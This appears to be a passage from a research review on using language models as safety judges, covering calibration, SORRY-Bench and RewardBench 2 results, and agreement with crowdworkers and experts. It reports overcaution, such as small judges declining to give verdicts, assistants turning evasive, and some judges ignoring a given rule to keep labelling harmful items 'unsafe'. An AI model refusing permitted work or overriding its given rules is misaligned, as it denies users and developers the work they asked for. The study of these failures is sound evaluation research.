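The mean was better for every judge without reasoning, but only for GPT-4o with it. Wang and colleagues also had the judges score both replies in one prompt or name the better one. Across all three formats, the mean beat the most likely answer on the Safety pairs in 10 of 12 comparisons without reasoning and 6 of 12 with it. Many of these differences are under a point, so the count is more informative than any single comparison.

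### Labels and flags need different things

Training labels mainly need probabilities that match how often the judge is right, because these probabilities set the score gaps that the preference model learns. When reasoning adds little accuracy, a good default is to have the judge answer directly and to use its probability unchanged. When reasoning adds a lot, the developer can keep the reasoned verdict and make its probability less extreme, preferably with a correction fitted to labelled pairs or by averaging over several chains of reasoning. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) also recommends giving uncertain verdicts less weight in training. Soft labels do this automatically, but if the judge gives 99% to everything, the developer can't tell which verdicts are doubtful.

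To flag content well, a judge must score harmful items above nearly all safe ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A judge that gave every item a 1% chance of harm would be perfectly calibrated on traffic that was 1% harmful, but its scores couldn't separate harmful items from safe ones. A fitted correction that keeps the scores in the same order can't improve that separation. Clamping would make it worse, because with a ceiling of 60%, for example, all items above that level would tie.

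Reasoning is easier to justify when a developer can tolerate more false alarms, for instance because people review everything the judge flags. At a 15% false positive rate, the four larger general models in Apple's test caught about as much harm with reasoning as without it, with gaps of at most 1.3 points. Reasoning didn't improve detection even then, but it would give reviewers an explanation to check.

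## How do prompted judges compare with models trained on labelled examples?

A developer can train a judge on labelled examples, as a classifier or a preference model, instead of prompting a general model. Trained judges have usually been more accurate than prompted ones when their training labels followed the same standard as the test. They are only slightly more accurate than large prompted judges, and on one safety test a prompted judge matched them by using guidance drawn from 100 labelled examples.

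### Judging whether a reply complies

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, made the broadest comparison. They assembled 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories, and collected 16 replies to each from various models. Half of the replies answered the original instruction, and half answered an altered version, such as one in slang, cipher or another language. Six of the researchers labelled the 7,040 replies and found that about 30% complied with the instruction. They used 2,640 replies to train judges and 4,400 to test them. On 100 replies that all six labelled, the average kappa between two researchers was 0.905, so they applied nearly the same standard.

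That standard is narrower than harm. A reply complies if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it also includes warnings. A hateful reply that gives no such help therefore counts as a refusal. Sound legal advice counts as compliance because the categories include advice that a model may not be qualified to give. A commercial tool that scores text for toxicity had a kappa of 0.01 on this task.

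The table gives kappa multiplied by 100. The solved examples were six labelled replies to the same instruction, and the fine-tuned judges had trained on the 2,640 labelled replies.

| Judge | Plain prompt | With reasoning | With solved examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.9 | 74.9 | 79.6 | not tested |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.6 | 32.0 | 74.4 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.4 | 39.6 | 60.7 | 83.8 |
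| Gemma 7B | 54.4 | 43.3 | −54.6 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.8 | 60.5 | 13.6 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.1 | −50.9 | 0.6 | 80.8 |

After fine-tuning, every model in the table scored between 80.8 and 83.8, regardless of its size or earlier score. Even BERT, an older model with 110 million parameters, reached 74.6 after fine-tuning, higher than Llama-3-70B with a plain prompt.

GPT-4o was closer to the fine-tuned judges than kappa suggests. The paper's detailed figures imply that it agreed with the human labels on about 91.4% of replies, compared with 91.8% for fine-tuned Mistral and 93.2% for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 4,400 replies, chance could explain Mistral's lead over GPT-4o but probably not GPT-3.5 Turbo's. GPT-4o missed more of the complying replies than Mistral did (20% compared with 7%) but wrongly flagged fewer of the refusals (3.5% compared with 9%). Mistral took about 11 seconds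 to judge one model's replies to the 440 instructions, while GPT-4o took about 260.

The fine-tuned judges had been trained on six labelled replies to every instruction in the test, an advantage they wouldn't have in ordinary use. But GPT-4o gained only 0.7 points when its prompt included six labelled replies to the same instruction. Most of the benefit of training therefore probably came from learning what these researchers generally counted as harmful, rather than from familiarity with particular instructions.

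Xie and colleagues tested four published safety classifiers, all trained on many examples labelled by a different standard from the one used in the test. The classifiers scored between 37.2 and 60.6, and GPT-4o with a plain prompt beat all four by a wide margin. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" scored 37.4, about the same as the weakest classifier.

### Judges that decline to judge

Solved examples helped the three larger models in the table and hurt the three smaller ones. Reasoning helped only Mistral. Xie and colleagues noticed that the small models often reacted to the unsafe instruction in the prompt and declined to give a verdict, which counted as disagreement with the human label.

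Missing verdicts, which count as errors, explain how a judge can do so much worse than chance. Llama-3-8B with reasoning was right on about 16% of replies. Reversing its verdicts would not make it right on all the rest, because some of those replies received no verdict.

When given solved examples, pretrained models, which haven't learned to refuse, did much better than chat models. The pretrained version of Mistral scored 71.4 and the chat version 13.6. For Gemma, the scores were 64.0 and −54.6. Safety training can make a small assistant worse at judging safety. These results support Bai and colleagues' decision to take most of their harm labels from a pretrained model.

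GPT-4o's lower score with reasoning seems to have a different cause. Reasoning raised the share of refusals it identified from 96.5% to 97.9%, but lowered the share of complying replies it identified from 79.6% to 72.0%. Its judgments of what counts as substantial help apparently became stricter, which moved them away from the researchers' standard.

### The preference model of 2022

A trained model can also do worse than a prompted judge because it has learned its labels well. The main chart in the Constitutional AI paper compares prompted judges with a preference model trained on crowdworkers' choices. Bai and colleagues collected the choices about harm in earlier work by asking which reply was more harmless. A stock reply such as "I can't answer that" is completely harmless, and the researchers believe that their question produced a lot of data favouring evasion. They suspect another cause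 was that workers chose the more harmful reply at each step of the conversation instead of the more harmless one.

A preference model that had faithfully learned the crowdworkers' standard would fail the newer test items that penalise evasion.

Even a small number of comparisons that penalise evasion could change the ranking. Suppose that 60 of the 438 comparisons do so, and that the preference model is right on 30% of those and 90% of the rest. It would score 82% overall. A prompted judge that was right on 84% of both kinds would score higher, despite being worse on the other 378. The near tie at 52 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence about which method recognises harm better.

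Penalising evasion changed human ratings too. When crowdworkers compared the finished assistants in 2022, Bai and colleagues told them to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness between an assistant trained only to be helpful and one trained on human harm labels was then much smaller than in the team's earlier tests. The team had also switched crowdworker suppliers, which may explain part of the change.

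### Google's comparison on the same kind of labels

Lee and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the same collection of human labels to train a preference model and to test a prompted judge. On harm, the judge's best prompt matched 72.1% of the labels, and the preference model matched the same share of labels held out from its training. On helpfulness, the preference model matched 76.0% and the judge 69.1%. The preference model evidently learned something about helpfulness from the labelled examples that the prompt didn't convey.

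The tie is only approximate. The judge was the largest PaLM 2 model, while the preference model was one of the smallest. The researchers also chose the judge's prompt from ten candidates by comparing them on the same pairs used to score it, which slightly inflates its score. Noise in the human labels may have lowered both scores and hidden a difference between them.

Lee and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two assistants, one with a preference model built from the AI labels and one with the preference model built from human labels. Human raters called 88% of the first assistant's replies harmless, compared with 76% of the second's and 64% of those from the model both assistants started from. Three people rated each reply, and the first assistant's lead over the other two models was statistically significant. After adjusting for reply length, the rates were 91%, 78% and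 64%.

The preference model trained on AI labels produced the more harmless assistant, even though it matched slightly fewer of the held-out human labels (69.7%) than the model trained on human labels (72.1%). The assistant's greater harmlessness therefore doesn't show that the AI labels were individually more accurate.

One possible reason is that the labels and the final ratings measured different things. The labels recorded which of two replies was safer, while the raters decided whether a single reply was harmless, a test that an evasive reply passes easily. If the AI labels favoured refusals too strongly, many of them could have been wrong about which reply was better, and training on them could still have produced an assistant that almost never said anything harmful.

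The pattern of mistakes matters as well as their number. Suppose that people and a judge each mislabel 20% of pairs. If the human mistakes fall at random, the preference model learns a score gap of about 1.4 on every kind of pair. If the judge labels 95% of pairs correctly in four fifths of conversations but only 20% in the rest, the gap in most conversations is about 2.9, which pushes the assistant much harder toward safe replies. The judge's labels would probably produce a more harmless assistant than the human labels in most conversations and a worse one in the rest.

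The way Lee and colleagues selected the final assistants may also have favoured AI labels. For each assistant, they picked one of four high-scoring versions, partly by having a language model compare each version's replies with those of the starting model. An assistant trained on one language model's labels might have an advantage when another language model judges its replies.

An assistant's quality is a poor measure of the accuracy of the preference model used to train it. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained assistants with 17 preference models and tested the assistants on general skills. Preference models with accuracy scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good assistants. Some of the most accurate preference models produced poor assistants because they were built from a different base model than the assistant.

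### Preference models trained from written principles

Kundu and colleagues' largest preference model, trained on AI verdicts guided by principles about the good of humanity, scored higher on 500 harm comparisons than a model trained on human labels. Crowdworkers had decided the right answers, which should have helped the model trained on crowdworkers' labels, so this is stronger evidence for AI labels than the result on the 438 comparisons, where the researchers decided the answers themselves.

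But the two models differed in more than the source of their labels. The one trained on human labels had learned to reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas the other had seen no helpfulness comparisons. When a request is harmful, rewarding helpfulness can lead a model to favour the more harmful response. A fairer test would train both models on harm comparisons alone.

Kundu and colleagues also tested the effect of the principles alone. They had the judge label the same questions and pairs of replies twice, once with principles about five specific traits, such as a desire for power, and once with the general principles about humanity. The preference model trained with the general principles was better at recognizing ordinary harm, and using a wider range of questions improved it further.

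The researchers then trained an assistant with the general preference model, which was itself trained without human labels. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, crowdworkers rated the assistant as harmless as one trained with the usual Constitutional AI principles and human labels of helpfulness. With more training it became evasive, and its harmlessness rating fell because the crowdworkers had been told to penalise evasion. An automatic score that predicts how harmful crowdworkers would rate a conversation, and that doesn't treat evasion as a fault, still ranked it the most harmless of the three assistants compared.

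### Which approach leads now?

The Safety section of RewardBench 2 contains 450 requests, each with one reply that declines and three that comply. The model must pick the one that declines, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues checked every item by hand. They tested preference models and prompted judges. For each prompted judge, they tried two kinds of prompt and reported the better result.

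Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, tested newer judges on 350 of these requests and used the other 100 to write guidance. A language model compared the judge's attempts at those 100 cases with the right answers and proposed several judging procedures. A program kept the procedures that worked best on them, and the language model added more specific principles. The best version was added to the judge's prompt, without changing the judge's parameters.

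| Judge | Type | RewardBench 2 Safety | RewardBench Safety | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Preference model | 96.9% | | Malik and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Preference model | 96.7% | | Malik and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted | 90.9% | | Malik and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted | 89.5% | | Malik and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 88.1% | | Malik and colleagues |
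| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Prompted, with guidance | 96.4% | 92.6% | Yue and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted, with guidance | 93.3% | 89.1% | Yue and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Prompted | 77.1% | 92.0% | Yue and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 69.6% | 86.4% | Yue and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Prompted | 68.0% | 88.1% | Yue and colleagues |
| RRM-32B | Trained to reason | 55.1% | 85.0% | Yue and colleagues |
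| RM-R1, 7B | Trained to reason | 44.4% | 76.4% | Yue and colleagues |

On RewardBench 2, the best preference models and DeepSeek with guidance are effectively tied, since their scores differ by half a point and each has a margin of error of about two points. Prompted judges without guidance score at least six points below the best preference models. Neither study tested the strongest general models of late 2026, which may match the best preference models with an ordinary prompt.

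DeepSeek probably improved from 68.0% to 96.4% mostly by learning to prefer refusals, not by getting better at recognising danger. The right answer in this section is always the refusal, so a judge can score 100% by always choosing it, and a hundred labelled cases are plenty to show that pattern. In one item, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun. A judge that picks a helpful guide over a refusal may recognise the risks but favour letting adults take them.

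Results on the older test, *RewardBench* (2024), support this reading. Some of its safety pairs favour answering the request, so a judge cannot do well by always preferring refusals. Guidance raised DeepSeek's score there by only 4.4 points, removing 37% of its errors, compared with 89% on the newer test.

Written criteria can also make a judge worse if they don't reflect the labellers' standard. Yue and colleagues had models write a new rubric for each request without seeing the replies or any labelled cases. Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 Safety fell from 69.6% to 41.1% when it used its own rubrics, and DeepSeek's fell from 68.0% to 60.9%. When a harmful request asks for a detailed guide, the rubric probably lists what a good guide would contain, which favours replies that comply.

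Reward models trained to reason did badly on safety. RRM-32B scored 97.8% on RewardBench's reasoning section but was less accurate on both safety tests than Qwen3-8B with a plain prompt. Yue and colleagues used the same prompt for every judge instead of the one each model's developers had designed, which may have lowered these models' scores. Still, the result fits the earlier experiments with Qwen 3, in which reasoning helped far more with maths and code than with safety. When Yue and colleagues turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, its RewardBench 2 score rose from 59.0% to 85.1% on maths but fell from 69.6% to 65.6% on safety.

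For preference models, the choice of training labels mattered more than model size. Malik and colleagues trained several versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The best version trained on 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o scored 86.7% on safety, and the best one trained on 80,000 comparisons selected from existing collections scored 92.0%. Trained on both sets, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% and a 70-billion-parameter one scored 88.4%. Because GPT-4o labelled the larger set, some of these models were trained on a prompted judge's labels.

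## How do AI judges compare with crowdworkers and other human raters?

The Constitutional AI paper compared large models with crowdworkers, whose judgments are a weak benchmark. Earlier that year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of some 320 pairs of replies, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The pairs covered helpfulness as well as harm, and the researchers suspected that this sample was unusually hard. Anthropic had screened the crowdworkers by how well they wrote. It also let them decide what "harmful" meant, so some of the disagreement may come from different definitions.

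### How often do people agree about harm?

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) measured agreement on harm alone. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations in which a crowdworker had tried to make an assistant misbehave, using a five-point scale for how well the attempt had succeeded. Agreement among the reviewers and the crowdworker who made the attempt (the attacker) was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and also leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. Attackers rated about 35% of all attempts in the project as successes. If the reviewers did the same, a kappa of 0.55 means that two of them agreed on about 80% of conversations.

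Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because raters lack the knowledge to judge a response. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their workers could tell whether instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine were any good.

People disagree about the general quality of replies too. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors chosen partly for their ability to spot harmful text agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The rate was 77.3% in a separate group that had produced none of the training data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), even the researchers agreed with each other on just 73% of pairs of summaries, rising to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons.

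Human raters agree much more when they have training and clear rules. *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of questions and answers labelled for harm, used 70 full-time annotators. At first, they agreed with the researchers on 60–70% of items. Over two months, as the researchers replaced overly simple criteria, agreement rose to 88–92%. The six researchers who labelled SORRY-Bench agreed even more closely, though on the narrow question of whether a reply complied with a request.

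### Why agreement can't show who is better

Random errors in human labels lower the measured agreement of even a good judge. If the judge is right on a share a of yes-or-no items, the labels are right on a share q, and their mistakes are independent, then

agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

A judge that is right 95% of the time scores 72.5% on labels that are right 75% of the time, and swapping the two accuracies gives the same score. Readers therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the judge is much better or much worse than the people who labelled the test.

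The 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers is just as ambiguous. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time. If the two groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right about 75% of the time.

When several people label the same items, researchers can check whether their mistakes are independent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, single labellers agreed with the researchers on 72% of pairs of summaries, and the majority vote of three labellers agreed with them on 77%. If labellers and researchers were all equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 72% agreement would mean each person was right 83% of the time, and the majority of three would agree with the researchers on 78% of pairs. The actual figure was only one point lower, so the labellers' mistakes were probably close to independent, at least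 on summaries.

An AI judge may make some of the same mistakes as the human labellers, for instance if both overlook harm in a politely worded reply. If the judge and the labels are each right 75% of the time, they agree on 62.5% of items when their mistakes are independent, 100% when their mistakes are identical, and 50% when their mistakes never overlap.

A third rater helps. On a set that is half harmful and half harmless, with mistakes equally likely in both directions, the formula becomes

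kappa = (2a − 1)(2q − 1).

If three raters make their mistakes independently, their three pairwise kappas are enough to work out each rater's accuracy without an answer key.

### Crowdworkers against the same reference

Another way to compare people and models is to score both on the same answer key. Bai, Jones and colleagues cite a mean human score of 75% on the 221 HHH comparisons from 2021, and their own preference model scored 86%. Later in 2022, prompted models passed 90%, well above the paid annotators' score on the Russian version. But Anthropic's researchers wrote the answer key, so the models may have scored higher than people partly because they had learned those researchers' standard.

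In the same paper, the largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from crowdworkers' labels. This fits the idea that training averages out individual workers' mistakes.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compares crowdworkers with a prompted judge more directly, though on how well assistants support people's agency rather than on harm. In the study, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 replies, with about five ratings per reply. The researchers measured agreement with alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. OpenAI's o3 model had an alpha of 0.583 with the average human rating, whereas individual workers had an alpha of 0.320 with the average of the other workers. The comparison slightly favours o3, because its reference averaged one more person's rating, but that advantage is too small to explain the gap. When the researchers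 reviewed disagreements between o3 and the workers, they tended to agree with o3.

None of these studies ran the ideal test, which would score crowdworkers' and AI judges' harm labels for the same replies against a consensus of experts.

### Trained annotators and experts

AI judges come close to trained annotators when they have a specific rule to apply. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six annotators decided whether replies committed a particular violation described in a rubric. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9% of 90 comparisons (kappa 0.76), and the AI judge agreed with the annotators on 86.7% of 180 comparisons (kappa 0.71). If all their mistakes were independent, these kappas would imply an accuracy of about 94% for the annotators and 91% for the judge. With so few items, that difference could easily be due to chance.

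Judges do even better when they are given the right answer. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how AI systems that control robots respond to risks, GPT-5 compared each response with a reference answer. Its agreement with human raters ranged from a kappa of 0.88 to 0.97, depending on which part of the response it was checking. These scores mostly measure whether the judge can match a response to an answer, which is easier than deciding what is dangerous. A judge can also do well when the human raters wrote its rules. In Kumar and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini matched 93% of the labels that two of the researchers had agreed on.

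Experts are harder for AI judges to match. For *FUSE* (2026), a test of dangerous capabilities, three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 50 replies for harm. The AI judge ranked the replies in a broadly similar order (a correlation of 0.63 with the experts' average) but scored them 18.4 points higher for harm on average. The gap was smallest for the most harmful replies, so the judge mainly overstated the harm of milder ones. Subtracting 18.4 from every score would therefore make the scores too low for the most harmful replies, where accuracy matters most.

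*FUSE* also claims that a judge can't match the experts' consensus more closely than the experts match each other, which isn't true in general. If it were, the ceiling would be low, because the experts' verdicts on harm had a kappa of 0.68. But if three experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, any two of them agree on 68% of items, while their majority vote is right on 90%. A perfect judge would therefore match the majority on 90% of items, and even a judge no better than a single expert would match it on 74%. To compare a judge with an expert fairly, researchers should leave that expert out and score both against the remaining experts, much as *HumanAgencyBench* did with crowdworkers.

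High raw agreement with experts can also be misleading. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two mental-health experts marked about 90 AI counselling replies as harmful or not. An AI judge agreed with them on 77.9–86.8% of items, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33–0.39. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced at least 64% agreement. The judge caught more than 91% of the replies the experts called harmful, so where agreement was lowest, most of its errors must have been false alarms.

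In other settings AI judges are too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had two clinicians and four AI judges assess whether medical answers showed appropriate uncertainty. On 50 answers, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. The difference was weaker against the other clinician, so part of the judges' apparent error depends on which clinician they are compared with.

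### Native speakers in seven countries

People should do better than AI judges when the task requires knowledge of local laws and customs. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with replies in several languages. The jailbreak items were requests for help with locally specific harms, such as forging a South Korean property record to steal tenants' deposits. The cultural items were ordinary requests with a hidden local taboo, such as using red ink for name tags in South Korea, and the judge had to decide whether the reply took the taboo into account.

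In each of seven countries, one native speaker who had lived there for at least 15 years labelled 100 jailbreak replies and 50 cultural ones. GPT-5.2, the study's main judge, agreed with these speakers on 82.9% of the jailbreak replies and 87.6% of the cultural ones. The researchers also used kappa to compare three judges in five of the countries.

| Pair of raters | Jailbreak replies | Cultural replies |
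|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Human and Gemini-3-Flash | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Human and Qwen3.5-397B | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B | 0.84 | 0.78 |

On the cultural items, the judges agreed with the human about as well as they agreed with each other. On the jailbreak items, Gemini and Qwen agreed with each other much more than with any other rater. Their kappa of 0.84 implies that they gave the same verdict on about 92% of replies, but they matched the human on only 80.3% and 84.2%, respectively. Together, these figures imply that both judges contradicted the human on the same 14% or so of replies, roughly 70 of the 500. If they had disagreed with the human independently, they would have both done so on only 3%.

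Gemini and Qwen may have made the same mistakes, or the lone annotator may have been wrong. If Gemini, Qwen and the human made independent mistakes on a balanced set, the three kappas between them would imply that the human was right about 85% of the time, Gemini 92% and Qwen more than 99%. But GPT-5.2's kappa with the human would then be about 0.49, and it was 0.65. So either Gemini and Qwen share mistakes, or GPT-5.2 and the human do. A second annotator in each country would have helped settle this and shown how often native speakers agree with each other on this task.

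Choi and colleagues flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations to check whether errors by the judge could change their conclusions. The ranking of the tested models barely changed. As they acknowledge, this doesn't rule out systematic errors, such as a judge consistently misreading replies in one language.

### Agreement among AI judges

Human labels are expensive, so researchers sometimes check an AI judge only against other AI judges. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the safety of their models' replies, then had three other models judge 500 of the same replies. Each agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on about 98% of them. Nobody labelled the replies by hand, so the result shows that the judges were consistent but does not show whether they were right.

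Even the consistency may be less impressive than it looks, because most of the models in that study rarely gave harmful replies. If two judges each flagged a random 5% of replies, they would agree on 90.5% of them, and agreement of 98.1% would give a kappa of 0.80. Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. If 10% of replies are harmful and every judge misses the same half of them, the judges agree on every reply and are right on 95%, but catch only half of the harmful ones. All four judges in this check used the same prompts, so a badly worded rule could have misled them all in the same way.

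*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether agreement among judges predicts accuracy, using 6,642 human labels of replies to harmful requests, many of them written as jailbreaks. It found no reliable link. On several requests, four specialised safety classifiers were nearly unanimous but repeatedly contradicted the human labels. The researchers also measured each classifier's accuracy on the replies that the other three had all got wrong. If the classifiers made mistakes independently, this would have been about the same as its overall accuracy. For three of the four classifiers, accuracy fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30% on these replies.

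Errors in the human labels could explain part of that drop, because they would lower every classifier's measured accuracy. But when the researchers checked 90 of the labels, they agreed with about 95%, so label errors probably don't explain most of it. The low overall accuracies are less informative because the test included only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out those that are easy to recognize as safe.

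Closely related models may be especially likely to share mistakes. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), several OpenAI models looked for the step where an AI agent went wrong. Two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with GPT-5.5 or o3. Some of that gap was noise, because GPT-5.5 and o3 often changed their own answers when asked again. A panel of judges from different developers would be a better check, but even those judges may share mistakes, as Gemini and Qwen may have in *XL-SafetyBench*.

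Low agreement is easier to interpret, since judges that contradict each other can't all be right. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three open models of different sizes judged about 280,000 responses and were unanimous on only 22%, less than the 25% expected from three coin tosses. This suggests that at least one judge was misapplying the rubric. The responses included answers to general-knowledge tests, so the problem wasn't limited to judging harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed most on whether a reply was a refusal. Their agreement was close to zero, after correcting for chance, on the cultural sensitivity of replies about violence. The judges in *XL-SafetyBench* agreed much more on cultural items, probably because they only had to decide whether the responding model had noticed one particular taboo.

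### When people reasonably disagree

So far the formulas have assumed that every item has one right answer, but some disagreements about harm aren't mistakes. The researchers and annotators behind *BeaverTails* initially disagreed about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control and the legalization of marijuana, and about how much a reply's harmlessness should depend on whether it is correct. If a reply gives bomb-making instructions that would never work, the labelling rules in *A Coin Flip for Safety* count it as harmful because the assistant tried to help. A chemist who was asked whether the reply endangers anyone might reasonably call it harmless.

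A label can still be correct in the sense of following a written policy. The rise in agreement on *BeaverTails* shows that the annotators learned the researchers' policy, not that the policy is right. A judge that scores 90% on such labels is good at applying that policy, but might score much lower on labels based on another developer's policy.

Without a policy, the label usually records what one person or a majority thought. If a share s of people would call a reply harmful, no judge can match a randomly chosen person more often than s or 1 − s, whichever is larger. Suppose people split 95 to 5 on 70% of replies and 60 to 40 on the rest. The best possible judge would then match a random person on 84.5% of replies, and neither a larger model nor more reasoning could remove the remaining disagreements. For the contested replies, the most accurate answer gives the majority's view a probability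 of 60%, which can only be recorded with a soft label.

Asking people from the relevant culture doesn't always help either. Choi and colleagues had two native speakers per country rate how strongly people there would react to the breach of a local norm. Their agreement averaged only 0.50 on weighted kappa, which penalizes larger differences more.

Discussion is one way to separate mistakes from differences in values. The researchers who compared summaries agreed far more often after discussing their comparisons, which suggests that most of their disagreements came from oversights, though some people may have given in. Researchers could run the same experiment with judgements of harm. If people still disagree about an item after discussion, it should have a range of acceptable verdicts or separate labels for each group of raters, because a single answer key would count a defensible judgement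 as an error.

### Which people can a judge replace?

A strong AI judge is probably at least as accurate as a typical crowdworker who has only brief instructions, although the best direct comparison didn't test judgments of harm. With a clear written rule and a yes-or-no question, AI judges agree with trained annotators almost as often as the annotators agree with each other. They don't yet reliably match specialists. On dangerous chemistry and biology, mental health and medical advice, AI judges often set the threshold for harm too low or too high. In those fields, a developer could use a judge to rank replies by likely harm, but should have experts set the threshold.

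## Does accuracy on test sets carry over to new cases and new rules?

A judge may match trained annotators on a test set because it is applying the rule in its prompt, or because its training gave it a sense of harm that happens to fit that rule. The score would be the same in both cases until the developer changes the rule or users bring up something new. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and counted how many verdicts changed.

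The 13 judges ranged from a model with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and included three classifiers built for safety work. One test set had 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which required local knowledge. Another had 194 English items with slang or events from after July 2025, which is later than most of the judges' training data. In the main experiments, the judges classified users' requests. Classifying replies gave similar results.

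Each judge classified every item five times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then changed the prompt and measured the flip rate, the share of items on which the majority verdict changed. If adding an explanation changes 20 of 194 verdicts, the flip rate is about 10%.

### Explaining unfamiliar terms

Annotators had written a short explanation of each new term. Adding these explanations to the prompt raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average, from about 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smaller gpt-oss model gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. With explanations, Llama 70B and Command A scored competitively with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

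This experiment comes close to testing whether larger judges do better because they know more, and the result suggests that knowledge is part of the reason. But Llama 70B and Command A have 70 and 111 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that a small judge can catch up. The scores also stayed low even with the explanations. A judge that flagged every item in this set would have an F1 of 0.48, so the judges must have been making many other mistakes.

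On the multilingual set, explanations did not consistently help, probably because the judges already knew most of the local terms. The judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of items there, and changed them about twice as often on the set with new terms. They were more likely to change a verdict when the item contained words rare in web text. Explanations from the wrong item caused fewer changes and no significant loss of accuracy.

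A low flip rate isn't always a fault. One request asked why people online kept writing "learn Chinese", a taunt aimed at athletes who play badly. Explaining the slang changed no verdicts, but the question seems harmless either way.

Alloula and colleagues also added two to four solved examples to the prompt, with either correct or swapped labels. The table gives average F1.

| Solved examples | Multilingual set | New terms | SORRY-Bench |
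|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Right labels | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Swapped labels | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

On the first two sets, examples with swapped labels did not lower the judges' accuracy, so the judges can't have been taking their standard of harm from the examples. But on SORRY-Bench, swapped labels lowered average accuracy, mostly because of a few weaker judges.

### Changing the definition of harm

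The basic definition covered five categories, such as self-harm and misinformation, and generally treated neutral information about them as safe. Removing this definition from the prompt changed average accuracy by at most two points. A test that uses an ordinary definition of harm therefore can't show whether the judge is following the definition in its prompt.

Alloula and colleagues then wrote two variants. One classified all information about self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. The other classified any mention of the five categories as unsafe, including a request for self-harm support resources. Annotators had recorded the category and severity of every item, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under each variant. On the multilingual set, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only 5% on average. Their accuracy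 fell by up to 15 points.

Overall accuracy understates this failure. Suppose a judge is perfect under the old definition, and a new definition changes the correct verdict on 15 of 100 items. If the judge updates its verdict on 5 of those 15, it is still right on 90% of all items, but on only a third of the affected ones.

The words "safe" and "unsafe" may be part of the problem. In another test, the judges sorted items into classes "1" and "2", with the same categories but no mention of safety. This made little difference under the basic definition, but under the variants the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, though still fewer than they should have. They could evidently apply the new definitions to the items better than their safety verdicts suggested.

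However, the neutral prompt may have changed more than the labels. In a published version, it directly specifies which content belongs in each class, whereas under the safety prompt the judge must decide how severe the content is and then base a verdict on that. Swapping only the labels would show how much their wording matters.

Most judges could apply a rule unrelated to their training. When told that any mention of a ball sport was unsafe, most were right on more than 95% of texts about sports and school subjects. The researchers also had them apply this rule to the multilingual set, where nothing mentioned sport and the right verdict was always "safe". Most judges applied it correctly here too, but the Claude models and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya labelled 15–45% of the truly harmful items "unsafe". Reluctance to call a dangerous request safe may be good in an assistant, but it makes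 a judge's labels follow the standard of the company that trained it rather than the rule it was given.

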